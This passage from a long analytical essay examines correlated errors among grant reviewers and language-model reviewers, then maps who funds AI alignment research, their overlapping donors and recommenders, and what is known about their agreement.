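With three reviewers, individual error is the main problem. Recruiting them from three pools helps about as much as adding a fourth reviewer from the original pool, which would raise the share to 0.34. With eight or more reviewers, the shared error is larger than the remaining individual error, and each additional reviewer from the same pool helps less. Twelve reviewers from three pools do slightly better than an unlimited number from one.

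A funder that looked only at reliability would miss the shared error. The Spearman-Brown formula gives twelve reviewers from the same pool a reliability of 0.80, which seems excellent, but merit accounts for only 0.48 of the variance in their average.

These figures assume that outsiders judge as well as insiders do. Li's evidence from NIH suggests that specialists know useful things that other reviewers don't, and a small pool of specialists may also have a clearer idea of what else people in the field are trying. If outsiders' individual errors are larger, the advantage of using three pools shrinks. With three reviewers, it disappears once the individual error variance of the two outsiders is about 40% larger than the insider's. With twelve reviewers, eight of them outsiders, the outsiders' variance would have to be 2.6 times the insiders'. So a funder with only three reviewers per proposal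 may do better to choose people who know the subject well, even if they share some prejudices, while a funder with a dozen should draw on all three pools.

Real pools are also never fully independent. Two groups of biologists may distrust each other's methods but have learned the same error from a textbook as students. An error that all three pools share would remain in the right-hand column.

A funder can look for a pool's shared error by sending some proposals to a second pool as well. In the example, two reviewers from the same pool correlate at 0.25, while two from different pools correlate at 0.15, because they have only merit in common. The gap of 0.10 is due to the first pool's shared error, assuming that both pools are equally noisy. Even with 200 proposals, each reviewed by one same-pool pair and one mixed pair, the sampling error in the gap would be about as large as the gap itself,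 so a foundation that reviews fifty proposals a year couldn't detect it.

### How many independent judges a panel contains

Another way to describe the loss is to ask how many fully independent judges would be as accurate as the panel. Say each of $n$ judges makes errors with variance $v$, and any two judges' errors correlate at $r$. The variance of their average error is $v(1 + (n-1)r)/n$. For $m$ independent judges it would be $v/m$. Setting the two equal gives

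$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) made this comparison for experts advising a decision-maker and found that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. The formula is also used in survey statistics, where Leslie Kish applied it in 1965 to correct for similar answers from people in the same cluster.

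In the example, $r$ is $0.10/0.85$, or about 0.12. Three reviewers are worth 2.4 independent ones, and twelve are worth 5.2. As $n$ grows, $m$ approaches $1/r$, so no pool, however large, is worth more than 8.5 independent reviewers. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives the same $1/r$ limit for a large group of experts who estimate probabilities.

The correlation in the formula is between errors, not scores. A funder that used the score correlation of 0.25 would treat agreement about merit as shared error and conclude that its pool could never be worth more than four judges. Funders can't calculate the right $r$ because they don't know what the proposals deserved. The formula also assumes that all judges are equally noisy and equally correlated. Two reviewers from one laboratory in a panel of strangers would break that assumption, though not by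 enough to matter much.

### An applicant who tries five funders

A shared pool of reviewers matters more to applicants when several funders use it. If an applicant applies to five funders that each accept 20% of proposals, the chance of at least one grant is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, when the decisions are independent, and 20% when all five funders make identical decisions. The applicant gets one grant on average in either case, but identical decisions mean getting either all five grants or none.

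Most real cases fall in between. Suppose the five funders' scores have the variances from the example and their averages follow bell curves. If each funder asks three different people from the same pool, the applicant's chance of at least one grant is about 49%. If each funder has its own independent pool, it is about 56%. Noise in individual reviews helps applicants here, since even a pool that dislikes a proposal will sometimes produce three reviewers who don't. If each funder instead asks twelve people from the shared pool, the chance falls to about 37%, because the funders' decisions become more alike as well as more accurate.

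Agreement should worry a funder when it comes from shared error, but it isn't necessarily bad. Five funders with perfect judgement would make identical decisions, and completely independent decisions would mean that the reviewers had no common idea of merit.

Hiring offers a parallel. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated firms that use language models to screen real résumés, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had picked at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20% got none. Some of those people were probably unsuited to the job, so not all of the 20% is a loss.

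The same simulation complicates the case against a shared pool. When each firm could hire only one person and each person could take only one job, applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model. A few applicants had several offers to choose from, and the jobs they declined went to other people. Grants may work the same way, because a researcher who wins five grants for one project usually can't accept them all. Firms hired the best people when they all used the newest models, which made similar mistakes but fewer of them. They did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. So funders shouldn't give up much accuracy just to be different from each other.

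But applying to more firms helped less when the firms shared a model. Applicants to 30 firms were about seven times as likely to be hired as applicants to one when the firms picked at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

### When funders follow one another

Funders with separate reviewers can still make the same decisions if they watch each other. Suppose five funders consider a project in turn. Half of such projects are worth funding, and each funder's own review is right 70% of the time. Each funder knows what the earlier ones decided but not why, and follows its own review when the evidence is evenly balanced.

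Suppose the project is good, but the first two reviews are wrongly unfavourable and both funders reject it. The third funder's review is favourable, but it has two unfavourable reviews to weigh against that one, so it rejects the project too. The fourth funder can tell that the third would have rejected the project either way, so it learns nothing from that decision and is in the same position, as is the fifth. Economists call this an information cascade, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published an early paper on it in 1992. In this example, all five funders reject a good project 9% of the time, compared with 0.2% if they ignored each other's decisions.

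Yet each funder has a good reason to defer. The third funder is right 78% of the time, compared with 70% alone, and the fifth is right 82% of the time. But deferring hurts the applicant, as well as later funders who might have learned something from an independent opinion. However many funders decide in turn, their accuracy never exceeds 84%, while a majority vote among 25 independent reviews would be right 98% of the time. Funders could avoid most of this harm by writing down their own assessment before asking what others decided, and by sharing their reviews instead of just a yes or no.

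Deferring to an earlier funder makes most sense when it knows something the later one can't easily find out, such as the results of a previous grant or what the applicant's former colleagues said. It makes much less sense when both funders consult the same reviewers, because the second rejection then mostly repeats the first. A rejection is also weaker evidence than an acceptance. Suppose a fifth of proposals deserve money, and a funder accepts 20% of proposals, half of which are deserving. An accepted proposal then has a 50% chance of being deserving, while a rejected one has a 12.5% chance, which isn't far below the 20% it started with. A funder that treats an earlier rejection as a serious warning is usually overreacting.

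There is some evidence that reviewers move towards each other's scores. In an experiment reported in *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues had 277 medical faculty members evaluate 47 early-stage proposals, then showed them made-up scores supposedly given by other reviewers and let them revise their own. Because the scores were made up, anyone who moved towards them was picking up an error, not another expert's knowledge. Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’* reports that very highly cited reviewers changed their scores 24% less often than others, and that women were 13.9% more likely than men to change theirs. Misha Teplitskiy told the magazine that it is generally good to take serious experts' opinions into account, but that he was worried that some groups did so more than others. If the most famous reviewers in a pool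 are also the least willing to change their scores, the pool's shared opinion will tend to be theirs.

In Lane's experiments, evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing low scores than they raised them after seeing high ones. This suggests that a run of rejections may start more easily than a run of acceptances.

In ordinary grant review, British research councils show panel members the outside reviewers' scores and comments before the members enter their own preliminary scores. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) reports that panel members' scores correlated with each other at 0.38, compared with 0.24 for outside reviewers' scores. The panel members scored only shortlisted applications, which should have lowered their agreement. Reading the same reviews probably explains part of the difference. Panel members may also interpret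 the scale more consistently, as Thelwall and colleagues suggest, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

### Language models as reviewers

Some funders hope that language models can take over part of the reviewing. The same study tested six models on two sections from each of 2,267 British applications. The best model correlated with individual reviewers at 0.19, not far below the 0.24 correlation between reviewers. All six were small enough to run inside a secure system, so a stronger model with the full text might do better.

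Adding more models may not help much, however, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when the models came from different companies.

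Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for independent judges to nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimated from pooled answers, not from ten particular people, that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same kinds of question. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested up to 32 models and still got about two independent votes by this measure. They got as many as 6.5 when they instead measured the variety of the models' errors, so the exact number shouldn't be taken too seriously.

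*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the more basic objection that two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will look dependent even if they have nothing else in common. Kohli's result mostly holds up. When each model's errors were shuffled among questions of similar difficulty, the average correlation was only 0.06. But the questions were sorted into only three levels of difficulty, so some of the remaining correlation may come from differences in difficulty within each level.

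Reviewing grants is more like forecasting than like classifying sentences. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Part of this high correlation is unavoidable. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would make the same error on each question. Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data.

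Nobody has measured how far models' errors about grant proposals correlate, because nobody knows what scores the proposals deserved. The closest study is Sandström and Thelwall (2026), *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, in which several models scored 142 old Swedish fellowship applications. The models' scores correlated at 0.34 with each other but at only 0.22 with the experts' average. The models' scores evidently have something in common that the experts' scores lack, which could be shared error or something the experts missed.

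A funder with three reviewers from one small pool might therefore benefit from adding a model as an outside fourth reviewer, but much less from adding a second or third model. The risk is greater if many funders use similar models to screen out weak applications, because if one model misreads a proposal, the others will probably misread it in the same way. The Spanish foundation La Caixa already uses models for this screening, and human reviewers do a quick check to catch mistakes.

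## Who reviews alignment grants, and what is known of their agreement

Public records partly confirm the complaint that a few acquaintances decide which alignment work gets funded. One funder supplies most of the money, two people there can approve a typical grant, and several smaller funders share donors, software and evaluators. The records contain much less information about whether these people agree with each other.

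### Where the money comes from

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates how much each funder outside the AI companies gives. The amounts are in millions of dollars, and the staff numbers include only people who work on AI safety.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 400 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 13 |
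| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | 8 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | 2 |

The Long-Term Future Fund, once one of the main sources of small grants, now gives about $3 million a year and has one staff member. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI. Two British public bodies also fund alignment work. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in 2025 with about £15 million, and the research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for a programme on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees.

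Coefficient Giving accounts for more than 70% of the bulletin's 2025 total and a little over half of what it expects for 2026. These shares are rough because some money that one funder gives to another is counted twice. "AI safety" here covers much more than alignment research, including policy work, journalism and training programmes. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2025 funding for technical safety, security and field-building at $351 million, twice the 2024 figure. The organisation committed about the same amount in August 2026 alone. The closest figure to spending on alignment research is the more than $150 million in grants that Coefficient's technical team made in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from the research training programme MATS.

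### Two signatures at Coefficient Giving

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. A programme officer investigates a possible grant and recommends it. Coefficient says that under its current rules, a typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person. This resembles DARPA's design, in which an officer can fund a project that most advisers disliked.

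In 2026 the organisation approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving, its largest AI safety grant so far. Two grantmakers, Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott, recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute took 12 days from first conversation to approval. The announcement describes only the typical case, so it isn't clear whether grants of this size went through extra checks.

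Several of the people making these decisions used to work in the field they now fund. According to their Coefficient Giving staff profiles, Jake Mendel came from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception; Matt MacDermott came from LawZero, a nonprofit developing safer kinds of AI; and Max Nadeau did interpretability research. The exception is Peter Favaloro, the director of the technical programme, whose profile lists graduate work in economics and a job at the investment firm Bridgewater.

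Coefficient says it has too few grantmakers. In a May 2026 recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it told applicants that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year and might direct over $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually sit unspent for another year. It had closed one of its public requests for proposals because its staff were spending more time identifying gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them.

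Coefficient's reason for that change is that good applications weren't arriving for the gaps it considered critical. But when an officer decides that an organisation ought to exist, finds someone to run it and then recommends the grant, the officer is partly judging their own idea. The second signature may be the only check by someone who didn't help design the project. An NIH panel, by contrast, compares applications that scientists chose to send.

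### Twelve recommenders and one funder

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It uses a method called the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"), which Tallinn developed with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. Twelve temporary evaluators, called recommenders, took part in 2025. Six sat on the main track, three on a freedom track and three on a fairness track, but all of them could fund any eligible application.

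At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about 40 people called speculators hold budgets totaling roughly $20 million for quick grants, according to a copy of the fund's description on the Longterm Wiki. An application is guaranteed a place in the main round only if a speculator has funded it. The fund reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had such a grant. That figure excludes applicants whom the speculators turned down and no recommender brought into the round, so it doesn't show what share of all applicants were evaluated.

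Recommenders draw a curve for each proposal showing how valuable they think each additional dollar would be, instead of giving it a score. In the 2021 round they set three numbers for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how quickly the value fell in between. The software then let each recommender in turn assign $1,000 to the applicant whose next dollar they valued most, until the money ran out. Tallinn decides how much money each recommender allocates and can adjust the results at the end.

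Turn-taking helps applicants with one strong supporter. Suppose six recommenders control $20,000 each. One values the first dollar to project X at 10, falling steadily to zero at $100,000, while the other five think X is worthless. All six value the first dollar to project Y at 6, falling steadily to zero at $200,000. The supporter of X spends the whole $20,000 on it, since even the last dollar is worth 8 to them. The other five give $100,000 to Y. If the fund instead averaged the six recommenders' valuations, the first dollar to X would be worth only 1.7. The last dollar to Y would still be worth 2.4 if Y received the entire $120,000, so X would get nothing.

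This is deliberate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says that the process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion. In effect, each recommender has a golden ticket that can be divided among many projects. In 2025 the fund also added a simulated thirteenth recommender, whose curves were the average of the other twelve recommenders' curves. This simulated recommender accounted for $3.6 million of the $34.3 million recommended in the round.

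Recommenders have little time. They must at least skim every application that a speculator has approved, but needn't evaluate each one fully. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who served in 2021, 2024 and 2025, wrote that he put in well over the required hours in the last two rounds and still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) calls heavy use of rules of thumb inevitable. He had struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support. Small ranking errors matter more now, because a good project can lose to another good one.

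### Committees and individual regrantors

The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, has used a small committee to review applications. Its managers said in 2023 that one of them investigated each application, the others voted on it from –5 to 5, and the fund supported those with a high enough average. The *AI safety funder bulletin* says the fund is in a transitional period, so this procedure may have changed.

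Manifund gives budgets to people it calls regrantors, who can each fund a project without asking a committee. It made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000, and publishes them all. Supporters of the model argue in *Regranting in 2026* (2026) that many people have the specialised knowledge or personal contacts to notice a few good opportunities, and that giving such people budgets is easier than hiring professional grantmakers. An applicant whom one regrantor turns down can ask another. But a regrantor who finds projects through personal contacts will mostly find people who already know a regrantor.

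Grants of this size can pay one person for a few months, whereas Coefficient's grants averaged about $1.8 million in 2025. The regrantors add many separate opinions about who should get started in the field, but together they controlled only about 1% of the money.

### Ties on the record

Some of the fund's recommenders lead organisations that apply to it. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), were recommenders on the main track in 2025, and that round recommended $1.6 million for MIRI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Deger Turan, the chief executive of the forecasting site Metaculus, as a recommender for 2024, and the 2025 round recommended $750,000 for Metaculus. Habryka and Beth Barnes were recommenders in 2021. The 2025 round recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure,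 which Habryka runs, and $548,000 for METR, an AI testing organisation that Barnes founded.

The fund has a rule for conflicts of interest. In the 2021 round, recommenders declared their conflicts and the group voted on them. A member with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but couldn't otherwise join the discussion or give it money. The 2025 figures fit such a rule, since only $46,000 of MIRI's $1.6 million came from the main track and nearly all the rest came from the freedom track. They don't show whether the presence of two MIRI leaders influenced the other recommenders. Such a rule also has no effect on how Bourgon and Soares judged groups that share or reject MIRI's view of the problem.

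The membership partly changes between rounds. Three of the nine recommenders who let the fund publish their names in 2025 had also served in 2024. They were Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and Irene Solaiman. Scott Alexander, a 2024 recommender who also runs his own grant programme, announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* that he would help evaluate grants again in 2026. Several recommenders stay anonymous each year, so the overlap could be larger.

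Funders also fund one another. Coefficient has supported BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants in 2026, and a fund called AISTOF gives through Manifund. The Foresight Institute, whose *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offer grants, office space and computing power, was due $175,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. The clearest case is Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in 2026. Its first money comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others, and it uses the S-process. An applicant who tries Lightcone Commons after being rejected elsewhere is therefore asking for money from some of the same sources, though different people may evaluate the application.

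Its predecessor, Lightspeed Grants, ran alongside the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) second round of 2023 and was also funded by Tallinn. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* attributes $9.6 million of that round's $21.3 million to Lightspeed. According to the post *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, donors had to look for opportunities among friends and acquaintances, set up their own foundation, or give their money to a fund that explained few of its grants.

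Funders also advise one another. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give, so its staff's opinions can affect grants not counted in its own totals. Longview, the second-largest funder, also works mainly by recommending grants to donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund may show applications to other funders, and in 2025 it published a further list of recommendations for donors who wanted to give beyond Tallinn's budget. Sharing information saves applicants and donors work. It could also lead funders to follow one another, although nothing on record shows how often a donor changes a decision because of it.

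Coefficient also draws some junior staff from programmes that the same pool supports. MATS has offered fellowships in which trainees co-lead grant investigations at Coefficient, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $289,000 for MATS in 2025.

Some of the funders are also connected through their investments. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends heavily on AI. Part of this is documented. Anthropic's announcement of its first large investment round, in 2021, listed Tallinn as the lead investor, with Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) among the others. Schmidt funds Schmidt Sciences. People or organisations behind four of the funders in the table therefore invested in Anthropic, though the announcement doesn't show what any of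 them owns today. New money may come from similar sources, as *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links a further $40 billion a year to two stock market listings.

Several of the listed funders share the same few donors, methods and people, so an applicant who approaches five funders may get fewer than five independent judgements. This does not establish that the funders favour friends or protect an investment.

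### Why two funders pay for different groups

In the comments under Coefficient's recruiting post, Scott Alexander asked about an apparent contradiction. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes people on for a month or two, and they give millions to groups that seem good and short of money. He wrote that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund must be doing harm. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million.

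Coefficient's reply gives several reasons why a group it likes might still need money. The group may want donors other than Coefficient, or may have found a use for more money since its last grant. It may be waiting for a busy officer to look at its renewal. More money might also do some good, but less than Coefficient's other options. The reply adds that Coefficient is happy to support many of the fund's grantees generously. In some other cases, it has private information that makes it more pessimistic, and it wonders whether recommenders with more time would have made the same choice.

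So two funders can give to different organisations without disagreeing about any of them. The reply is one side's explanation and includes no specific cases, but it is a reason not to infer funders' opinions from their lists of grants. Another commenter suggested an obvious remedy that remains untried, which is for Coefficient to tell the fund which reason applied to which applicant.

In its reply in that thread, Coefficient named four colleagues it had recruited early in their careers, and a reader complained that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. The claim, if true, covers only four people and does not show how they judge research.

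### How Open Philanthropy judged MIRI

The best-documented judgement of a single alignment organisation dates from 2016, when Open Philanthropy considered a grant to MIRI, whose research was then mainly on agent foundations. Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers and several outside academics to read papers that MIRI had picked as among its strongest. The advisers thought that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other work the funder might support. Open Philanthropy summed up their view by comparing the papers to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI less than it had considered, but still gave $500,000, partly because it valued MIRI's early role in drawing attention to the subject and wasn't certain of its own assessment.

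In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The change was due in large part to a new review by a machine-learning researcher, who was very positive about MIRI's work on logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Open Philanthropy wrote that the reviewer was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by at least one of its close advisers and by the wider field. It had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as enthusiastic. Most of its advisers remained sceptical, but Open Philanthropy now thought there was a better case that MIRI's research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

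This looks like a champion outweighing a critical majority, which may have been sensible for a funder looking for rare successes. But it isn't clear evidence that reviewers disagreed, because they had read different papers. MIRI published the logical induction paper after the reviews in 2016, and it may have been better than the earlier papers. Open Philanthropy also gave a reason unrelated to quality. It had by then made other AI safety grants, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

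A funder that keeps asking for opinions will also eventually find an enthusiastic reviewer. If each of ten qualified reviewers independently has a 10% chance of loving a project, the chance that at least one does is about 65%, whatever the project's merit. Open Philanthropy reported the balance of opinion along with the favourable review, so readers can judge whether this happened. Few later alignment grants come with nearly as full an explanation.

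The academics could check MIRI's mathematics, but its importance depended on MIRI's research agenda, and the people best placed to judge that agenda were either working on it or had chosen a different one. Open Philanthropy's advisers were part of the same small community. For example, Open Philanthropy disclosed on its page about a 2017 grant to OpenAI that two OpenAI researchers were also Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

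### A second look at proposals NIH had rejected

In 2016 and 2017, Open Philanthropy also tested another funder's judgement by inviting scientists who had failed to win NIH's Transformative Research Award to send it their proposals. The award is meant for unusually bold projects. Open Philanthropy received 120 proposals and funded four research groups, with $10.8 million in total.

Open Philanthropy's four grants from 120 proposals rejected by NIH don't show that NIH was right about the other 116, or that it missed four excellent projects. Open Philanthropy chose the number of grants to suit its own budget and aims, and it didn't review the proposals that NIH had funded. It might have turned down most of those too. To measure agreement, it would have needed its reviewers to assess both funded and rejected proposals without knowing the earlier decisions, as in the Australian experiment with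 duplicate applications. The exercise does show that a private funder can obtain another funder's rejected proposals by asking the applicants.

### Expert opinion about agendas

Joe O'Brien and colleagues also surveyed 53 specialists on which kinds of work deserve support, asking them to rate the importance and tractability of research areas from a list of 105. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the results in 2025 as *Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities*. The areas rated near the top included predicting which abilities emerge as AI systems grow, testing systems for dangerous knowledge and deception, and monitoring AI agents. All but one of the specialists named at least one area they considered both important and tractable.

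A ranking based on averages doesn't show which areas divided the respondents. The respondents also judged topics rather than proposals, and two experts who agree that monitoring AI agents is important may still disagree about a proposal to do it because one thinks the method will fail. The specialists could also agree because they have learned the same priorities from each other, like reviewers from one school of thought. The institute is itself part of the funding pool, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $572,000 for it in 2025.

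Funders reveal some of their preferences when they invite proposals. Coefficient's 2025 request for technical research offered about $40 million across 21 research areas, with more available if enough good applications arrived, according to the Longterm Wiki (2026). Applicants outside those areas would have known before writing anything that their chances were poor. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, a survey of the field that volunteers update every year or so, lists some of the people, papers and funders behind each research agenda. It helps readers see which agendas have several funders and which have only one, but it doesn't show how much each funder gave or which agendas had applications refused.

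### Published allocations in place of scores

Neither funders nor outside researchers appear to have published any statistic on reviewer agreement for alignment grants. There is no equivalent of the Norwegian ICCs or the Australian duplicate applications.

The closest substitute is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list, which shows how much each track gave to each of 88 entries. About 86% of the money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, though much of that was for policy and other work besides alignment research. The main and freedom tracks each gave money to 46 of the 88 entries, but the amounts they gave are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03 across the whole list.

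Some of the contrasts are striking:

| Organisation | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
| Palisade Research | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 |

The 0.03 correlation should not be treated as an ICC, because the S-process discourages recommenders from paying for the same thing twice. Once the freedom track has given MIRI $1.5 million, a main-track recommender who likes MIRI just as much will see little value in giving it more and will spend the money elsewhere. Two people with identical opinions can therefore end up with opposite allocations. The tracks also had different purposes, Tallinn adjusted the weights, and conflicts of interest kept some people from funding some groups.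 The list also leaves out every applicant that got nothing, which would lower a correlation even between scores.

FAR AI, a research nonprofit, got nearly three-quarters of its money from the simulated average and little from any track, as would happen if many recommenders rated it fairly highly but few put it first. MIRI got nothing from the simulated average, either because the average opinion of it was low or because the freedom track had already met most of its needs. The published amounts are not enough to tell which.

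Agent foundations did better in this pool than its critics' opinions might suggest. Seven of the 88 entries support this kind of theoretical work by small groups or individuals, including the Agent Foundations Field Network, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory and the researcher John Wentworth. Together they were due about $1.7 million, or 5% of the round. The freedom track supported all seven, the main track supported six, and the fairness track supported none. The fairness track's result means little, since its recommenders had a different brief and only $1.8 million to give, and they passed over 67 entries in all. In a process where one enthusiastic recommender is enough, having a recommender who takes theory seriously can decide whether such groups are funded.

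The fund also marks grants that a recommender wanted to disown publicly. It marked only two in 2025. One was to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, which was due $667,000 although at least two recommenders objected. Recommenders can disagree with a grant without publicly disowning it, so they didn't necessarily agree about the other 86 grants.

Much better data already exist. Every recommender at the Survival and Flourishing Fund enters a value curve for many of the same applications, and the system keeps the initial and final versions. The initial curves would show how far recommenders agreed before their meetings, for rejected as well as successful applicants. Comparing them with the final curves would show what discussion changed. The fund's rules let recommenders publish their own inputs if they protect the identities of anonymous colleagues and the privacy of applicants. Three or four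 recommenders could produce the field's first agreement statistic by publishing their inputs from a past round.

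## Whether the findings carry over to alignment funding

Since alignment funders publish no agreement statistics, anyone who thinks their reviewers neglect good work has to argue partly from other fields. The argument has four premises:

1. A few connected people decide a large share of the grants for alignment research outside the AI companies.
2. Their judgements share errors.
3. Those errors run against agendas that are new to them or come from outside their field.
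4. Agendas that they reject rarely find money elsewhere.

If all four premises are true, funders support a narrower range of agendas than merit warrants. The argument needs every premise. Without shared errors, for example, reviewers' mistakes would affect all agendas equally, and if rejected agendas usually found other funders, the mistakes would mostly just delay them.

### Few people and much of the money

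The first premise has the most direct support. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, in its update of 1 November 2026, lists funders that together expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety, including policy work, in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of that.

Some of the same people have kept making the decisions as funds have opened and closed. The Long-Term Future Fund shut in August. According to *Closing the LTFF* (2026), some of its managers plan to continue making grants part-time through Lightcone Commons and a smaller fund. At least four of the fifteen evaluators at Lightcone Commons (Zvi Mowshowitz, Nate Soares, Scott Alexander and Oliver Habryka) have also been recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million main round in 2026.

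Funders that share a donor can still judge applications differently. The fund's recommenders, who evaluated the applications for Moskovitz's $29 million, sometimes disagree with Coefficient's officers. The premise depends on how often the same people influence decisions at different funders, which nobody has counted.

### Do the reviewers share errors?

The study that comes closest to testing the second premise is *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), a project of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. Six researchers estimated how valuable a set of these grants had turned out to be relative to one another. The organiser chose friends and colleagues with good judgement and some knowledge of the field, and small reviewer pools tend to form the same way.

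The researchers first made estimates using two methods, comparing grants in pairs and arranging them in a tree. In many cases, one person's 90% ranges from the two methods didn't overlap for the same grant. Most of the group then talked for an hour and gave new estimates, and in most cases different people's new ranges overlapped.

Overlap between ranges is a lenient standard. For one grant, on a scale where all the grants together were worth about 100, one researcher's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000, which overlaps with nearly anything. Another's ran from –16 to 54 and a third's from 41 to 124. These two ranges also overlap, although the second researcher thought the grant might have done harm and the third was fairly sure it had produced at least two-fifths of the total value.

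The organiser called the convergence a weak positive sign of accuracy and suggested asking a separate group to estimate the same grants independently. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the six converged on the truth or on a common mistake. Each person's own two estimates conflicted, which suggests that individual error was large, so any shared error may have been a small part of the total.

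Linch (2022) wrote in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* that the lessons came mostly from more senior grantmakers and advisers, not from seeing how Linch's own grants turned out. Linch had been in the job for about four months and had few results to learn from. But if most grantmakers learn this way, they could plausibly pass on a mistaken rule of thumb for years before any result corrects it.

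Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund can also read each other's notes. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a recommender from the 2026 round describes a colleague whose value curves assigned no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of the curves after the recommender objected. A commenter who may have been that colleague replied that the original figure had made more sense in context. The changes made the two recommenders' curves more alike, whether or not the original figure was reasonable.

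*Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) claims that large regranting organisations are conservative and "make correlated mistakes". Mowshowitz gives no examples, and as an evaluator on a rival platform he earns 2% of the money that follows his recommendations. So the second premise is plausible, but no one has measured how much error the reviewers share.

### Does the error run against unfamiliar work?

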